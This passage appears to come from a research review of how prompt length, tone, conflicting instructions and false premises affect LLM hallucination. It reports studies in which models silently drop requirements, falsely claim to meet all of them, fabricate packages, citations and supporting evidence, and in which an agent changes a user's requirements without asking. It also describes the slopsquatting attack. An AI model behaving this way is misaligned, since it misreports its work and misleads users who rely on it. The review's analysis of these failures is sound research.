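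The scoring is also narrower than ordinary accuracy. Some questions were sensible and only the satirical answer was false, as when an article gives yoga as the second most common cause of death in the US. For those, the judges accepted any reply that didn't repeat the satire, even a wrong one. The drops therefore show that brief answers repeated more false stories, but not that they contained more errors of every kind.

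### Short answers to ordinary problems

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a large benefit from brevity. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and picked out the 115 problems on which small models had done better than large ones. Hakim then retested three small and four large models on those problems. One prompt set no length limit, and another allowed under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

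With the limit, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. The large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The effect on the gap between small and large models differed by subject:

| Problems | Small models' lead without a limit (points) | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
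| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

A negative figure means that the large models took the lead. Hakim attributes the gains to less "overthinking", in which long reasoning leads a model away from a simple answer. Long, mistaken reasoning accounted for roughly 40% to 80% of 100 failures by large models, depending on the benchmark. BoolQ was the exception, according to Hakim, because its questions require the model to combine several sentences of a passage, so the extra words help.

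The 26-point gain is much less general than it sounds, because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done poorly. Ganesh and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt can flip many individual answers. If some of the original failures came from incidental details of the wording, almost any new prompt would have fixed a few of them, and the small models, which Hakim selected for doing well, would have done slightly worse. The study didn't include a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect. Hakim does call the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the large models in the experiment were especially prone to overthinking.

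The experiment also didn't measure how brevity affects the other 1,370 problems. The 115 problems make up 7.7% of the total, so a gain of 26 points on them adds about 2 points to overall accuracy. A loss of just over 2 points on the rest would cancel it. The study is good evidence that long answers sometimes lead to errors on easy problems, but it doesn't establish that large models should generally answer briefly.

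### Long answers and their sources

A model writing from documents can also add information they don't contain. Levy and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer 50 questions three times from the same passages, changing only the instruction about length. The last column of the table shows their estimate of how the instructions would compare if all the answers were equally long.

| Instruction | Average length (tokens) | Claims supported by the passages | Adjusted for length |
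|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 86.2% | 79.1% |
| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 64.4% | 82.4% |

The detailed answers were the least faithful, but the order reversed after the adjustment. Levy and colleagues conclude that short answers have an advantage only because they contain fewer claims to check. This doesn't quite follow, because faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. If every claim had the same chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims would score the same on average as one with two. The lower score means that claims in the detailed answers were less likely to be supported.

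The model may simply run out of relevant material in the passages and continue from memory. The results by dataset fit this explanation. Length reduced support most on SQuAD, where the answer is usually a short phrase in the passage, and support for detailed answers fell to 53.9%. The link between length and support was weaker on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. Claims from memory may be true, but a user can't check them against the documents.

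The adjustment also rests on little data, because the detailed answers were about six times as long as the short ones and few were similar in length. The unadjusted figures matter more to a user choosing an instruction, since asking for detail makes the answer longer. There is also no sign that limiting an answer to one sentence helps. Answers with no guidance on length scored slightly higher, though with 50 questions the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also judged its own answers, but in a separate check on 50 answers its scores correlated well with those of two human markers (0.83 and 0.77).

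The purpose of the extra words also matters. Levy and colleagues also compared a prompt that demanded a single concise sentence with one that asked the model to cite a passage for every claim and to say when the passages were insufficient. On the same questions, faithfulness was 61.3% with the first prompt and 77.4% with the second, even though the second produced longer answers. About 11 points of the 16-point difference remained after adjusting for length.

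A faithfulness score can also rise when the answer is no better. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) identifies several shortcuts that raise the share of supported sentences: copying the source, writing less, writing emptier sentences and, at the extreme, refusing to answer. The paper therefore also counts how many supported sentences an answer contains in the model's own words. That count falls when the model writes less, so it serves the same purpose for long answers as coverage does for single questions.

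### How much to ask for

The number of claims explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose each claim in an answer has an independent chance e of being wrong. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. When the user needs only a date, a number or a choice between options, additional claims add risk and little value. Most of Hakim's problems are like this, with a sound question and a short correct answer.

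The same arithmetic is misleading when a length limit removes the most important claim. The answer "Italy" to the question about French institutions makes only one claim, and it is false. A longer reply might make several claims, including the one the user needs, that the story is satire. Short answers are therefore riskier when the question might rest on a mistake or when the answer depends on combining several parts of a text, as in BoolQ. A prompt could ask for a one-sentence answer unless something in the question is wrong, but none of these studies tested that instruction.

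A user who asks for a report or a detailed summary wants many claims, and a short answer would avoid errors by leaving out most of those claims. As a rough illustration, if we assume one claim for every ten tokens in Levy and colleagues' experiment, the short answers would contain about three supported claims and one unsupported, and the detailed answers about 16 supported and nine unsupported. Whether the 13 extra supported claims are worth the eight extra unsupported ones depends on how easily the reader can tell them apart, which is a reason to ask for citations.

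### Requests for a warmer tone

A request that doesn't mention length can still lead a model to add claims to its answer. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) took doctors' replies to 163 messages from prostate cancer patients and asked four models to make the replies more empathetic while keeping their meaning. The original replies averaged 66 words. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the medical facts in each version and check whether the doctor's reply supported every fact in the edited one.

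The original replies contained 934 facts, and the edited ones contained 1,194 to 1,429, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-14B, 21% to 25% of the facts in the edited replies had no support in the doctor's reply. These models also lost about a fifth of the original facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, with about 9% of its facts unsupported and 8.5% of the original facts lost.

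The models added the most to short replies. When the doctor had written fewer than 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 times as many facts as the original with Gemini and 1.9 times as many with Qwen. For replies of more than 600 characters, the ratio was close to 1. Luo and colleagues think the models treat a brief reply as incomplete. With Mistral, only 65% of the facts in edited short replies had support, compared with 88% for long ones. With Gemini, at least 90% had support regardless of length.

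When the instruction to Gemini changed from "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic", the share of supported facts fell from 91% to 80% and then 78%. Gemini kept about the same share of the doctor's facts each time, so the stronger wording mainly led it to add unsupported claims.

Some of these additions are harmless, such as a reasonable suggestion to use a bicycle seat with more cushioning. The check also compares the edit only with the doctor's reply, so a fact repeated from the patient's own message would count as unsupported. Two urologists measured harm more directly by reviewing Llama's edits without seeing the automatic results. They flagged 32 of the 163 edits, which patients would have read as the doctor's own words. The flagged edits included 13 that recommended follow-up the doctor hadn't suggested and 11 with clinical assumptions or inaccuracies.

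More specific instructions appear to help. Luo and colleagues rewrote the prompt to rule out the kinds of error an expert had found, then tried it with Gemini on the only 14 general medical questions. The share of supported facts rose from 89% to 93%, and the share of the doctor's facts that the replies kept rose from 95% to 99%. The language models that judged the new replies usually rated them less empathetic than those from the simpler prompt, but still warmer than what the doctors had written.

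## Instructions that contradict one another

Some requests contain conflicting constraints, meaning requirements that no answer can meet at the same time. A user might paste in an old brief with a 200-word limit and then add a list of points that needs 400 words. The model has to break at least one requirement, and the user may not know that they conflict. By contrast, an editor asked to make a doctor's reply warmer without changing its meaning can, at least in principle, do both.

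### What a model can do about a conflict

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, give the example of an email asking a software developer for a product demonstration. The request calls for exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. It also wants the email to open with "I hope this message finds you well" and to open with an apology. A model has four main options:

| Response | In the email example | Kind of failure |
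|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which length and opening the user wants | None |
| State the conflict and offer an alternative | Writes five sentences and explains why it didn't write ten | None |
| Silently drop a requirement | Writes five sentences without comment | Disclosure |
| Claim to have met them all | Writes five sentences and says the email meets every requirement | Hallucination and disclosure |

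Silently dropping a requirement leaves the user unaware that the answer is missing something, but it is not a hallucination in itself, because everything in the answer may be true. If the model then claims to have met every requirement, that claim is false and therefore a hallucination. A model can also fabricate something to make an impossible request look possible.

Submitting an answer sometimes implies that it meets the requirements. *CocoaBench* (2026) describes a task in which an agent, Codex, had to schedule four sessions to meet every participant's requirements, or report that this was impossible. No such schedule existed. Codex stopped checking too early and submitted a schedule that broke at least one participant's requirement, in effect falsely claiming that it worked. The task explicitly allowed it to answer "none", so the failure was in detecting the conflict, though a model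 can also detect a conflict and fail to tell the user.

### Detecting a conflict and telling the user

ConInstruct tests separately whether models detect contradictory instructions and whether they tell the user about them. He et al. wrote 100 basic requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote new requirements that contradicted them. Human annotators corrected the results and revised ambiguous conflicts. For instance, "The email must be brief" doesn't clearly contradict a required length of 150 to 200 words.

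In the detection test, the researchers asked each model whether an instruction contained requirements that can't all be satisfied. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, GPT-4o 84.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 67.1%. Answering "yes" every time would score about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash could barely tell conflicting instructions from consistent ones.

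Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected conflicts at a higher rate than its score suggests. It scored 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict, which a model would get by finding all 100 conflicts and raising 26 false alarms on the 100 instructions without a conflict (200/226). Its other scores are consistent with the same number of false alarms and imply that it found about 99% of the 864 single conflicts.

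He and colleagues then gave models the conflicting instructions as ordinary requests, without saying that they conflicted. GPT-4o sorted 3,600 responses from six models by how they handled the conflict, and its labels matched human labels for 98% of a sample of 400. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it told the user about the conflict only 45% of the time, asking for clarification in 36% of cases and openly resolving the conflict in 9%.

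The results show that inability to recognize the conflict can't be the main reason Claude doesn't mention it. The gap doesn't prove, however, that a model detects a conflict while writing and fails to report it. The detection prompt directs the model to compare the requirements and explain its reasoning before it answers. An ordinary request for an email doesn't, so the model may never make the comparison.

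*Silent Arbitration* (November 2026) found a similar gap when models were told to adopt two conflicting personas. Asked directly whether the personas were compatible, models called them incompatible in 33% of responses and mentioned some tension in another 63%. During ordinary tasks, they called them incompatible in 7% of responses, mentioned some tension in 43% and didn't mention the conflict in 50%. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini Flash-Lite raised the conflict unprompted more often than the other models.

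Scoring may be one reason models don't point out contradictory instructions, just as Kalai and colleagues argue that it encourages guessing. Tests of instruction following usually count how many requirements an answer satisfies, so a clarifying question would score badly. None of these experiments measured the effect of scoring.

### More conflicts, and which requirement gives way

Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when an instruction contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 18% of the time with one conflict and 64% of the time with five or six. It may simply have had more chances to mention one, since an independent 18% chance of commenting on each conflict would give a rate of 63% with five conflicts (1 − 0.82⁵) and 70% with six (1 − 0.82⁶). Qwen2.5-32B detected conflicts almost perfectly when asked about instructions that contained more than two, but it still rarely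 mentioned any in ordinary use.

When requirements conflict, their order affects which one a model drops. A study by He and colleagues tested conflicts over content, keywords and phrases, placing the conflicting requirement before or after the original. Models were more likely to follow whichever came later. This can be sensible if the user added the later requirement as a correction, but in a long brief with sections from several people, later requirements may not take priority.

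### Telling the model to look for conflicts

He and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to check for conflicts and, on finding one, to ask for clarification instead of doing the task. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification:

| Model | One conflict, no added instruction | One conflict, with it | No conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
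| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

None of the models asked unnecessary questions without the added instruction, so the last column shows how often the instruction caused them. If 100 of 1,000 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o with the instruction would correctly query 96 of them and needlessly query 360 of the other 900, so 79% of its questions would be unnecessary.

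These false alarms are harmful partly because the instruction told the model not to do the task. A model could instead write the email and add a note about the suspected conflict, or a product could show the warning separately. A false alarm would then take the user a few seconds to read, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Conflicts that are harder to see

The contradictions in ConInstruct are deliberately explicit, such as asking for both five sentences and ten. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested subtler ones with 100 short videos. For a cooking video, an instruction might ask the model to mention visible ingredients but also require every substantive noun phrase to refer to a person or a utensil. Each conflict involves two or three requirements that are reasonable on their own, and removing any one makes it possible to satisfy the rest.

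Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several smaller open-weight models, received the videos and instructions with no hint of a problem. They pointed out a conflict in only 60 of 1,000 responses, and in 54 of those they identified every requirement involved in the conflict. For 65 of the 100 instructions, no model reported the conflict.

Xu and colleagues then examined 152 responses that were well formed and accurate about the video. In 94.1% of them, the model attempted the task without acknowledging the conflict. In the other nine, it proposed a way to fix the instruction eight times and refused once. Of all 152 responses, 60.5% satisfied a convenient subset of the requirements and overlooked or broke the others.

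Xu and colleagues interpret the models' failure to mention the conflict as a failure to recognize it, but they didn't ask the models whether the instructions conflicted. ConInstruct shows that models that don't mention a conflict can often detect it when asked, so the 94.1% figure is a better measure of whether models disclose conflicts than of whether they detect them. The models may also have missed some requirements through ordinary mistakes, since even on a separate set of instructions without conflicts, the best model met every requirement only 53% of the time.

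One group of conflicts leads directly to hallucination because the instructions limited the model to what was visible in the video but also required something the video couldn't show, such as an exact hidden cause. The models reported 7% of these conflicts. A model that tries to supply the hidden cause has to guess, and the user may mistake the guess for a description of the video.

### Newer models on everyday tasks

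*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning travel and comparing products. The models could search the web, run code and ask questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol played the user. Each model did every task three times. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified the behaviour without being told which model had produced it.

Most GPT and Claude models explained conflicts and offered a workable alternative, with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. Song and colleagues show the full breakdown in charts, but their questionnaire about the habits of 14 of the models gives exact figures for the best response. All 14 always answered that they state the conflict and offer an alternative. The published similarity between each model's answers and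 its behaviour therefore equals the share of conflicts in which it actually did so:

| Developer | Stated the conflict and offered an alternative |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 75%; Sonnet 5: 58%; Haiku 4.5: 31% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 70%; Luna: 67%; Terra: 66%; gpt-oss-120b: 9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Max: 44%; Plus: 40%; Flash: 33% |
| Google | Gemma 4 26B: 33%; 31B: 29%; 12B: 27%; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 17% |

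The average is 42.8%. Some of the remaining responses disclosed the conflict but didn't offer an alternative. The study's "fabricates feasibility" category covers any answer that appears to meet the request through undisclosed changes, whether or not the model invented anything, so the figures can't be read as hallucination rates.

Models handled missing information similarly. When they lacked a fact they needed, the 14 models stated their assumptions and went ahead in an average of 35.5% of cases. The disclosure rate also includes cases where they asked the user, so this figure is only part of it. Qwen and Google models often filled the gap without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that assumes the user has a car. A user who relies on public transport might discover this only after booking a place to stay.

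The comparison between models is more reliable than the exact percentages. When at least two of the three human annotators agreed on a label, Qwen3.8-27B matched it 83.5% of the time, but all three annotators agreed on only 47% of labels.

*HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people find social services, includes a case where an agent silently changed a user's requirements and recommended the wrong service. No service matched both the user's postcode and available hours. The user had another acceptable location in mind but would mention it only if asked. Without asking, the agent dropped the time requirement and widened the search area. It could not have learned from its data which requirement the user was willing to relax.

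### Which habits prompting can change

Song and colleagues also tried to change 23 habits of two Gemma 4 models by adding an instruction to the system prompt. Each instruction asked for whichever behaviour the model had shown least often. On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of cases for the 31B model and from 3.3% to 21.5% for the 12B model. The averages conceal large differences:

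| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Use emoji and other decoration throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| State a conflict without offering an alternative | 1.0% → 7.8% | 1.3% → 9.7% |
| Leave out anything that depends on a missing fact, without explanation | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |

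The conflict figures are low partly because they include tasks with no conflict, where the requested behaviour was impossible. The instruction also asked for an unhelpful kind of disclosure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt can make these models state conflicts and suggest alternatives. The increase in questions is more encouraging, because asking is one way to resolve a conflict.

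Training Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 doing the same 86 tasks didn't reliably transfer Claude's habits. On new tasks, Gemma's overall similarity to Claude stayed at about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 under both training methods.

### An illustration: ten references from six sources

As an illustration, suppose a consultant gives a model six documents and asks for a complete report that cites only those documents and contains ten references. If each document counts as one reference, the request is impossible. The model could produce any of these reports:

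| Report | References | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the six documents and explains the shortfall | 6 | None beyond the shortfall |
| Cites the six documents without comment | 6 | Undisclosed shortfall |
| Adds four real outside sources without comment | 10 | Undisclosed breach of the source rule |
| Adds four invented sources | 10 | Fabrication |

A consultant who only counts the references would reject the first two reports and accept the last two, including the one with the fabrications. Comparing the reference list with the six documents takes a little longer but would catch both. The first report is the best of the four. The model could also ask, before writing, whether six references are enough.

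Two of the experimental results suggest that a model may break the source rule. In VCIFBench, 23 of the 25 responses with a clear preference followed a requirement to include something rather than a prohibition. In ConInstruct, models tended to follow the later requirement, which in this example is the demand for ten references. Neither experiment involved reference lists, so the results are only weak evidence of what a model would do in this case.

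The word "complete" can create a second conflict. If the six documents don't cover a topic the report needs, the model might write about it anyway and cite one of them. Checking the reference list wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cited document exists but doesn't support the claim. Asking for "up to ten" references removes the first conflict. The consultant can remove the second by asking the model to cover only what the documents support and to list any gaps.

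## Requests for things that do not exist and questions with false premises

Many requests assume that something exists. A consultant who asks for ten references assumes that there are ten, a programmer who asks a model to use a particular software package assumes that someone has published it, and a lawyer who asks for a case supporting an argument assumes that a court has decided one. Researchers call such an assumption a false premise when it is untrue. A model should point out the false premise, because if it goes along with it, it often has to invent the missing references, package or case.

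*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a question assumes that its subject exists. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open-weight models treated the invented things as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether the things existed, and 33.4% when asked what the names meant.

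Part of that difference may come from the scoring. Some of the names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", are almost self-explanatory, and a model that worked out a meaning from the words would count as hallucinating. Asking whether something exists also invites doubt, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would respond to a question that neither assumes existence nor questions it.

Models sometimes ask for clarification when a question lacks a key detail, but a false detail may be harder for them to notice because it fills the gap. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models adopted unsupported statements only when they could use them in their answers, even though the unusable statements were equally coherent.

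### Programming requests that no code can satisfy

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy. Some require something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package, function or setting that doesn't exist. A smaller group includes misspelled package names and familiar problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, each a small edit of an impossible request, and gave both sets to 17 open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

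The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the other 15% they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so the low refusal rate on impossible requests was not a trade-off for helpfulness on ordinary tasks. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate (23%) and CodeLlama 7B the highest (90%).

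About two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19%, the model noted that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, then wrote the code anyway. Excluding these would lower the hallucination rate from 54% to about 44%. The 44% is approximate because the judge and the human markers agreed on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time.

One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. Of the 17 models tested, 16 wrote as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Normally the installation would fail and the programmer would find out. But in an attack called slopsquatting, someone who has noticed that models invent a name can register it, so that the same command installs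 the attacker's code.

Models fabricated fictional npm packages 94% of the time but accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with ones that look ordinary. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that a misspelled name, unlike a fictional one, is close to the name of a real package, so a model that writes the familiar spelling gets the answer right without detecting the error.

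The rates also varied by programming language. They were 87% for Rust packages, 76% for C header files, 63% for both Go and Python modules, and 33% for Java. Perhaps npm has the worst rate because it contains so many small packages with compound names that an unfamiliar one doesn't stand out.

### What larger models still invent

Larger models did much better on the mathematical impossibilities and only somewhat better on things that don't exist:

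| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that don't exist | Fictional npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This makes sense given models' training data. Textbooks and forum posts often explain why certain algorithms are impossible, but almost nobody writes that a particular package doesn't exist. To recognize a fictional package from memory, a model would need to know the real ones well enough to be confident that this one isn't among them.

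Model size accounts for only part of the differences in the table. The smallest models were also among the oldest, and every model up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form that can reduce quality. The two gpt-oss models are a better comparison because they have the same developer and similar training. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The 120B version hallucinated slightly less often than the 20B version on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

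MiniMax-M3 was the exception, at 31% on plausible inventions and 50% on fictional npm and Rust packages. It reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable ones, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. Reasoning doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which doesn't reason first.

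The study included no closed commercial models, and those it tested answered from memory. A coding agent that can search the package registry can find out much more easily that a package is missing.

### Instructions and questions

Dasu and colleagues presented each request in one of ten frames, such as a task for internal documentation or a question from someone learning the language:

| Frame | Prompts | Hallucinated | 95% interval |
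|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal docs | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Modernizing a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare instruction | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
| Request from a tech lead | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
| "How can I…?" with a minimal example | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| "Quick question, how do I…?" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
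| Learner's question | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

The researchers emphasize the gap of 21 points (interval 8 to 34) between internal documentation and the two lowest frames, but this is weaker evidence of a framing effect than it looks. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the requests also differ between frames. Each rate is based on 21 to 32 prompts, and most of the intervals overlap. The comparison also picks out the extremes of ten frames. With intervals this wide, we would expect a gap of roughly 17 points between the highest and lowest even if the frame made no difference.

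Comparing all ten frames is more convincing. The three that ask how to do something have the three lowest rates, averaging 45% compared with 58% for the other seven. A 13-point gap between groups this large is unlikely to be chance alone, although this grouping was also chosen after seeing the results. Frames were assigned more or less at random, and their ranking stayed the same after adjustment for the type of request.

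Phrasing a request as a question probably helps somewhat. "How do I…?" can be answered with "you can't", while an instruction to write the code suggests that someone has already established that it is possible. Testing every request in all ten frames would give a much better estimate of the effect.

The content of a request matters more than its framing. Dasu and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in outcomes across answers the prompt and the model each explained. How often a prompt misled the 17 models explained 34%, while how often a model hallucinated across the 270 prompts explained 15%. The other half or so came from particular combinations of prompt and model, and from chance. Each prompt's average rests on only 17 answers, so chance inflates the prompts' share, but correcting for this would lower it by only about 3 percentage points.

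The 34% figure covers every difference between prompts, not just wording, and most of those differences are in what the user asks for. It also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Ten of them misled none of the 17 models, 11 misled all 17, and the rest fell in between. If every prompt had asked about a fictional npm package, differences between prompts would have explained much less.

Choosing a better model still matters. Dasu and colleagues write that replacing the worst model with the best would leave nearly all of the hallucinations that slopsquatting exploits. But in their data, MiniMax-M3 fabricated half of the fictional npm and Rust packages, while the smallest models fabricated all of them.

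### Requests for recent references

Users can also request more references than exist, or more than the model knows. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models list papers on about 100 topics in four fields, then looked up the references in three databases. Naser counted 74.1% of the references as hallucinated when the prompt was for "recent and influential" works, and 55.0% when it was for "seminal and foundational" works. All ten models did worse on recent works, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

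Naser's explanation is that many documents cite and discuss a classic paper, so a model sees its title and authors repeatedly in training. A recent paper may appear in only a few documents, or may have come out after training ended. This fits Kalai and colleagues' result that models tend to make errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. The differences between fields also fit Naser's explanation. Across the whole study, the hallucination rate was lowest for language processing and AI (26.6%), where much of the literature is free online, and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), where much of it is behind paywalls.

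The models tended to agree on real papers and differ on invented ones. Titles that only one model gave matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave.

The two prompts differed in more than their date range. One asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic. The other asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)" and a key paper for each, so a model had to identify advances first and then find papers to match. Both prompts came with instructions to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers the model was confident existed. A model that can correctly cite only five recent papers on shape memory alloy dampers can't follow both instructions. Some of the extra hallucination for recent works may therefore come from the quota of eight, which is easier to fill with classic papers.

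The study also defines "hallucinated" very broadly, as any reference that scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database record. Across the whole study, 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model check 75 references in that range by searching the web, 71 were real. Only 6.0% of the hallucinated references resembled nothing in the databases. If the same proportions held for both prompts, counting only references below 65 would reduce the rates to about 31% for recent works and 23% for classics. The difference between the two prompts is more reliable than either of the original percentages.

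Naser also tested prompts that told the models not to cite papers, and none of the 3,030 responses contained references. Naser concludes from this that hallucinated references are caused by the request. The result shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite, but it doesn't show whether they would invent references when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

The models in the study were small and mid-sized, and none could search. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11.4%, down from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had 56.8%, up from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5.

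### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked every reference by hand and counted one as fabricated only if they could find no matching publication. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three mental disorders, with one general overview and one specialized review of digital treatments for each:

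| Disorder | General review | Specialized review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

GPT-4o fabricated far fewer references for depression than for binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. The effect of a specialized topic is less clear. Specialized reviews had a much higher fabrication rate than general ones for binge eating disorder, but a slightly lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

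The demand for 20 references may explain this. Linardon and colleagues mention that researchers had run about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave 24 references for binge eating disorder and invented 11 of them, but gave only 17 for body dysmorphic disorder and invented four. This explanation is only a guess, because GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination and a second attempt might have gone differently. The references within a review are also not independent, so the study's significance tests overstate how certain the differences are.

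Fabricated references can pass a quick check. Of the 33 that included a DOI (a permanent link to a publication), 21 had a working link to an unrelated article.

Fabrication was more common in older models. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Specialized topics are still a problem, though. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated in neurocritical care, a small medical specialty.

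### Requests to confirm a false claim

A user can also ask for evidence that a false claim is true. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. They tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in late 2025 and early 2026, each with reasoning on and again with it off or at its lowest setting.

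The table averages their results over the six models:

| Request | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, with reasoning | True claims supported, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you verify whether…?" | 77% | 81% | 69% |
| "It has come to my attention that…" | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| "It is widely accepted that…", with a request for evidence | 65% | 70% | 78% |
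| "I have found credible sources…", with a request for an article | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| "Compile a comprehensive report confirming that…" | 43% | 53% | 84% |

As the requests became more insistent, the models agreed more with both true and false claims. If the test had used only true claims, demanding a report that confirmed the claim would have looked like the best way to ask.

A model that writes a one-sided report on request is arguably doing what the user wanted, so the bottom row partly measures how well models follow instructions. The reader still gets a report that argues for something false, sometimes with false evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report.

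### Whether reasoning helps

With reasoning, models rejected false claims more often, by about 4 points when the prompt asked a neutral question and about 11 when it demanded a report. For one model, Qwen 3 8B, the gain came partly from rejecting more claims of all kinds, and its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%.

In December 2025, Giskard released the second version of its Phare benchmark, which added reasoning models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than non-reasoning models at rejecting false claims put to them directly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was a premise in a leading question.

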